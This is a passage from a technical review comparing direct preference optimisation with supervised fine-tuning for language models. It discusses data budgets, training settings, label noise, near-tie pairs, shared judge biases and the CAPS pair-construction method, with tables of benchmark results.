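| | Judging is much easier than writing | Judging is about as hard as writing |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Sudoku; mathematics with an answer key | Infection diagnosis by two stated signs |
| Abstract criterion | The tone of a reply; a kinder explanation of a bad event | Triage of patient messages; contested hate-speech labels |

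When the answer is a single label, choosing the better label is the same task as giving the right one. This is an extreme case of the two-word experiment. Triage has an abstract criterion, but a physician who can say which of two labels suits a message has already classified it. The argument that answers are easier to judge than to write therefore cannot explain the large triage gains in Savage and colleagues' study.

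When a criterion is abstract, judging an answer is easier than writing a good one if the quality is apparent from the answer itself. A reader can tell a warm reply from a cold one in seconds, even if they can't define warmth or write warmly. Judging is harder when quality depends on something outside the answer. A physician has to read the whole hospital note to notice that a summary omits a changed medication, and by then could probably write the missing sentence.

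Many tasks combine both kinds of quality. A judge comparing two hospital summaries can see at once which is better organised but may miss the omission, so the preference labels will mostly reflect organisation. Random mistakes by judges would weaken the training signal, but a consistent preference for what is easy to see will lead DPO to move the model towards well-organised summaries that may still lack the medication. A developer could counter this by having judges check the summaries against a list of facts from the note. But if a physician has to prepare that list for every note, comparisons lose much of their cost advantage over written examples.

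## Amount of data, tuning and disagreement among judges

When a comparison costs almost as much as a written example, a developer has to decide how many of each to buy. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of budgets ranging from 100 to 20,000 examples to SFT, and the rest to DPO. The best split depended heavily on the budget. Training settings and the reliability of the preference labels can also widen or close the gap between DPO and SFT, even when the task's criteria stay the same.

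### Dividing a fixed budget

Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. Above that, mixtures of SFT and preference data did better, and the best ones contained a larger share of preference data as the total number of examples grew. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. The pattern was similar with KTO, so it isn't specific to the DPO loss.

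Skipping SFT hurt results most in mathematics, where the base model rarely wrote out its steps. After DPO alone on 10,000 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers that averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. Many rambled, and one sample answer repeated the same sum five times. Training on 1,000 SFT examples and 9,000 pairs instead reduced the average to 446 characters. The researchers report that allocating less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on mathematics benchmarks by 15–20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the SFT share rose.

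Raghavendra and colleagues report the same trend across tasks. If clear criteria made SFT sufficient, mixtures should have helped mainly with summaries and helpfulness, where GPT-4o judged the answers, and added little to instruction following and mathematics, which have exact checks. Mathematics comes closest to the clinical pattern, since even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone.

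The threshold of 1,000 examples may partly reflect the amount of training. The settings were the same at every budget: two passes through the data, 16 examples per update, and a DPO learning rate one-tenth of the SFT rate. With 500 pairs, DPO therefore received only about 62 small updates. It might have learned more from the same pairs with more passes or a higher learning rate.

These comparisons give a written example and a preference pair the same cost. For mathematics and instruction following, Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price of an SFT example from ten times the price of a preference label to one-fifth of it. After some initial SFT, preference data was still the better purchase unless the budget was small or a written example cost much less than a preference label. The estimates they cite for human work are similar, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for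 a preference label.

### Dataset sizes in the clinical study

The threshold matches the clinical results suspiciously well. Savage and colleagues trained on 300 passages for infection diagnosis, 1,300 messages for triage, and more than 4,000 examples each for the exam questions and summaries. Infection diagnosis, the only task in the article with fewer than 1,000 examples, was also the only one on which DPO brought no significant gain with either model. DPO also brought no significant gain on the preprint's laboratory task, which had 700 examples. Dataset size alone could have predicted every result except Mistral's failure to improve on urgency.

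However, each preference pair replaced an SFT example in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, whereas Savage and colleagues used each example in both stages, so adding DPO did not reduce the data for SFT. Savage and colleagues also set the number of training steps according to the validation error. At four pairs per step, as in the released infection log, 1,000 steps would cover the 300 passages about 13 times, so DPO did not lack training.

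DPO added nothing on the infection task because SFT's score was already near perfect. DPO has also helped with small datasets elsewhere, as when Nghiem and colleagues used it to gain six points on HateXplain with 768 labelled posts. Retraining the exam and summary models on 300 random examples would test whether dataset size matters for the clinical tasks. If DPO's gains disappeared, dataset size would explain much of the contrast with infection diagnosis.

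Reusing the same prompts for SFT and DPO may also have affected the gaps on clinical tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues never did this, because it had reduced performance in their early experiments. If it also reduces performance on clinical tasks, Savage and colleagues would have found larger gains from DPO with new prompts in the second stage.

### Learning rates and passes through the data

SFT settings can change the gap even when they hardly change the SFT model's score. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang and colleagues trained each of two base models with SFT at the usual learning rate and at a lower one, then ran DPO with identical settings. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for a judge's preference for long answers.

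| Base model | SFT learning rate | SFT | SFT then DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 | 19.4 | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 | 21.5 | 14.8 |

For Mistral, the lower rate raised the SFT score by one point and widened the gap by about half. But a better SFT model isn't always a better starting point for DPO. One of the alternative SFT losses gave Mistral a slightly lower score than ordinary SFT at the lower rate (6.5 against 6.7) but a higher one after DPO (23.6 against 21.5). Savage and colleagues chose each SFT model by its score on the development set, so they may have passed over models that DPO would have improved more.

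Wang and colleagues also ran DPO from models saved partway through SFT. They conclude that most of the benefit of SFT as preparation for DPO came within the first 150 steps, or 19,200 examples at their batch size. This fits the finding that a small share of SFT data can be enough before DPO.

The comparison can be hard to interpret when SFT and DPO are trained unequally. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. SFT ran for two passes through the data and updated all the model's weights. Because memory was limited, DPO ran for one pass and used LoRA, which updates far fewer weights. The table shows how many answers were acceptable out of 50 prompts for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness.

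| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| SFT | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| DPO | 18 | 23 | 41 |
| SFT then DPO | 22 | 33 | 55 |

SFT's lead of 11 answers over DPO could come from the loss, the second pass or the larger number of trainable weights. Pant concludes that SFT followed by DPO was best on every measure, but the combination produced two fewer harmless answers than SFT alone. Its overall lead was only three answers, and it had an extra pass of training. Continued SFT might have done just as well, and in *Sequent-Prover* it roughly did. The reward model that graded the answers was also trained on preferences from the same dataset, which may have favoured DPO.

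### Random mistakes in the labels

The DPO loss treats every preference label as correct. Suppose that one answer is clearly better than another, but judges pick the wrong one 20% of the time at random. Over many such pairs, the average loss for a scaled margin $m$ is

$$-0.8 \log \sigma(m) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, which gives a target margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.39. Without mistakes, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, so there would be no finite target.

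A margin of 1.39 still allows a large change in the model. With beta at 0.1, the odds of the better answer against the worse one rise by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. In a short training run, flipped labels probably matter more because they weaken the average gradient than because they lower the target margin. At the start of DPO, a flipped label produces a gradient as large as a correct label's, but in the wrong direction. With 20% of labels flipped, the average gradient is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal size. The random variation between pairs does not shrink with it, so averaging it out takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many pairs.

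Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound with the same dependence for a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. If $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs, the error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The proof covers a simplified model whose scores are linear in its parameters. The table's last column shows how many times more pairs are needed to keep this bound the same as with perfect labels. A developer could use the second column to estimate the flip rate from how often two judges agree on clear cases, assuming they make mistakes independently and at the same rate.

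| Flip rate | How often two judges agree | Target margin for a clear preference | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 2.94 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.41 | 25 |

Estimates of the actual flip rate differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% for most human annotation, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20–40% in labels from both human and model judges. Part of the difference may be definitional, because *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. By the formula above, 1,300 pairs are equivalent to about 470 perfect ones at a rate of 20%, but to only 52 at 40%.

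Chowdhury and colleagues correct for flips by changing the loss. If $L$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and $L'$ the loss for the opposite label, their robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)L - \epsilon L'}{1-2\epsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss for the correct label. An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses $(1-\epsilon)L + \epsilon L'$ instead. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, conservative DPO in effect counts the noise twice and lowers the target margin for a clear preference from 1.39 to 0.75. Both methods need an estimate of the flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning on held-out data.

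Allowing for noise in the preference data doesn't necessarily help when the data is ordinary. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several methods with DPO using three models and seven sets of test prompts. Conservative DPO won fewer than half of its comparisons with plain DPO in 18 of the 21 combinations. The starting SFT models did much worse, winning between 4% and 45% against plain DPO. DPO therefore improved on its starting point in every combination despite any noise in the preference data, though the study had no continued-SFT control.

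Cho and colleagues' method estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or uninformative, and adjusts the loss accordingly. Across a wider set of 57 combinations, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. This suggests label errors had been limiting DPO's performance. But the method bases its estimates on how strongly the model being trained already favours the chosen answer, so it could also reinforce the model's mistakes.

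### Answers of nearly equal quality

Judges make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the rewards of two answers differ by only 0.2, a judge picks the worse one 45% of the time, so the label contains almost no information about which answer is better.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested how such pairs affect DPO. They used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which a model scores the answers. In about half of its 61,000 pairs, the scores differ by less than one point. The researchers divided the pairs into three groups by the size of this difference and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. DPO worked best on the pairs with the largest differences and worst on those with the smallest. Starting with the largest differences also gave better results than training in a random order.

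SFT could still make use of the pairs with the closest scores. When Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the easier pairs and then SFT on the chosen answers from the rest, the model improved further. In their main experiments, they used SFT only for 7,387 pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.5. They attribute the benefit to likelihood displacement, which SFT avoids. Label noise could also explain it. If two answers are equally good, SFT does no harm by imitating either one, while DPO pushes the model away from an equally good answer.

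The comparison between the three groups does not isolate the effect of closeness, because pairs with large differences may also contain better chosen answers, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer matters a great deal. Still, the benefit from SFT on close pairs is harder to reconcile with the idea that DPO is the right method whenever quality is difficult to judge.

Abstract criteria can therefore widen or narrow the gap. They often allow many acceptable answers, so the model can learn something from a rejected answer that it doesn't learn from an example. But they also cause more disagreement among judges and more near-ties, so the model learns less from each pair. On the same task, a developer may see a large gain from DPO with many pairs and fairly consistent judges, but no gain with a few hundred pairs that judges disagree on.

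One physician labelled the clinical triage data, and the researchers removed ambiguous messages, so the recorded preferences probably contained less noise than they would in an ordinary clinic, even though the criterion was abstract. If several people with different habits had labelled every message, DPO might have gained less. SFT would also have done worse, because in a two-label task it learns from the same labels.

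### Preferences that look certain

Too little recorded disagreement can instead make DPO's penalty for departing from the reference model ineffective. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair of answers where judges always prefer the same one. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal DPO model gives the rejected answer a probability of zero. This is true whatever the value of beta, which sets the strength of the penalty.

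Preference data can make a moderate preference look certain. If each judge has an 80% chance of preferring response A to response B, a dataset with one judgement per pair can't show any disagreement. Even with five judges, all five will prefer A about a third of the time. A model with enough capacity can memorise these judgements instead of learning that the preference is only moderately strong. Developers can limit this memorisation by stopping training early.

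Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that RLHF has some protection that DPO lacks, because its separate reward model usually underfits such extreme preferences. They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds of a preference with the probability itself. This caps the difference between the two log-ratios at $1/\beta$, or 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Under DPO with the same $\beta$, the target difference would be 13.9 for a preference of 0.8 and 46 for 0.99, with no limit for a preference of 1.

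This suggests another reason why DPO may do worse on tasks with crisp labels. An unambiguous rule produces unanimous preferences, and DPO then has no finite stopping point. In the released infection log, for example, the rejected answers had reached a log-ratio of -148 after 100 steps. SFT has no finite stopping point in this case either, but its push on the model weakens much sooner, as in the two-label comparison. Some disagreement could help DPO by keeping the model closer to the reference, provided the data contain several judgements of the same or similar pairs.

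### Biases that judges share

Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as judges are right more than half the time, but a bias that judges share can reverse it. Suppose judges add 0.5 to an answer's reward for every extra 100 words. If the better answer has a quality advantage of 0.5 but is 200 words shorter, the worse answer gains 1.0 for its length and finishes 0.5 ahead. The better answer then wins only 38% of the time, and collecting more labels from these judges strengthens the model's preference for the longer answer.

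Methods designed for random noise may not correct systematic bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers flipped labels according to length, creating a bias towards shorter answers. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels, Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy data, ranked answers less accurately than ordinary DPO. A developer who measures only how often judges disagree would miss a bias that the judges share, since they would agree with one another.

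If the judge that scores the test shares a bias with the judge that labelled the training pairs, the measured gap can be too large. The risk is greater with abstract criteria because there is no exact check to expose the error. In Pang and colleagues' evaluation on AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the unadjusted win rate of the Llama 3 8B SFT model from 10.2% to 16.8%. With the adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 9.4%, so length accounts for about one point of the original 6.6-point gap if the adjustment works as intended. The adjustment does not cover other biases, such as a preference for confident wording.

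The evaluation can have a much larger effect. Pang and colleagues apparently tested the same two publicly released models as Wang and colleagues, an SFT version of Llama 3 8B and the DPO version trained from it. On the length-controlled measure, the gap was 5.6 points in the first evaluation and 11.5 in the second. If the models were the same, differences in how the researchers generated and judged the answers doubled the gap.

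### Pairs built around a written criterion

DPO may reinforce any feature that distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, such as better sources, clearer wording or greater length. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (CAPS), Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this ambiguity by starting from a written criterion, such as an instruction to cite primary sources.

For each criterion, a model writes several prompts where the criterion might apply, and a varied set of models produces 20 answers to each prompt. A judge model then gives every answer two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well it meets the criterion and one for its overall quality. The judge doesn't see the criterion when scoring overall quality.

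The method first discards prompts where meeting the criterion makes little difference to overall quality. It compares the average overall scores of answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't, and requires a difference of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. It also sets an upper limit because a very large difference may reflect a trivial contrast or too few distinct scores. For each remaining pair, it calculates an attribution ratio:

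$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is the difference between the two answers' criterion scores and $\Delta_B$ is the difference in their overall quality. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points on the criterion and by 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.6, which suggests that most of the difference in quality comes from something other than the criterion. However, the ratio compares only the sizes of the two differences. If the chosen answer leads by 6 on the criterion and by 3 overall, the pair passes with a ratio of 1, even if the entire difference in overall quality comes from length.

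The researchers then trained with ordinary DPO, without showing the model the criterion. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. HelpSteer3 contains 35,000 human preference pairs. The CAPS model for the first four tests trained on 20,000 pairs, and the one for the two legal tests trained on 6,000 pairs based on Chinese statutes.

| Test | Original model | DPO on HelpSteer3 | DPO on CAPS pairs |
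|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench, checkable instructions | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval, chat answers | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |
| PLawBench, legal practice | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| MSLR, legal reasoning | 55.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 |

DPO gained more from the CAPS pairs than from HelpSteer3 on every test, and the ordering was the same for the 14-billion-parameter model. The difference was small on IFEval and AlpacaEval and large on creative writing and legal reasoning. So writing down the criterion did not make DPO redundant, and it seems to have helped most on the creative writing test, where quality is among the hardest to define. But the prompts and answers also differed between the two datasets, so the criterion may not explain the whole improvement.

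A second experiment with Qwen3-8B gives a fairer comparison because all the pairs came from the same pool of answers.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| At random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| By overall quality | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| By the written criterion | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| By both, with the CAPS filters | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Replacing overall quality with the criterion changed the scores by -0.7 and +1.6 points. Using both with the filters did clearly better than using either alone. Part of this benefit may come from fewer wrong labels, since two scores that agree are more reliable than one, even when both come from the same judge model. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

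Random pairs raised the IFBench score by four points, which is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that a random choice sometimes agrees with a real difference in how well the answers follow instructions, but it should disagree just as often, so the two effects should cancel. The gain may be chance, or part of DPO's benefit on this test may not depend on the preferences. Lee and colleagues' mathematics results, where preferring wrong solutions also helped, raised the second possibility too. The preferences clearly mattered for legal practice, where random pairs lowered the score by almost eight points.

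Making the criterion explicit also costs money. The medical version of CAPS needed 5.38 million calls to the judge model to produce 2,000 pairs, which cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900. That is $0.80 to $0.95 per pair, more than the $0.67 that Raghavendra and colleagues cite for a human preference label. Trained on these 2,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 on a health benchmark, about the same as the 45.2 it scored with 35,000 pairs from HelpSteer3.

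CAPS shows that DPO can improve on the original model by more when the pairs follow a written criterion, but it doesn't measure the gap between DPO and SFT because its SFT comparisons used different data. For example, SFT on stronger models' answers to HelpSteer3 prompts lowered the IFBench score to between 23.3 and 24.3. To measure the gap, the researchers would have to run SFT on the chosen answers from the CAPS pairs. Those answers all meet the written criterion and have passed a check of overall quality, so SFT might also benefit from the extra selection.
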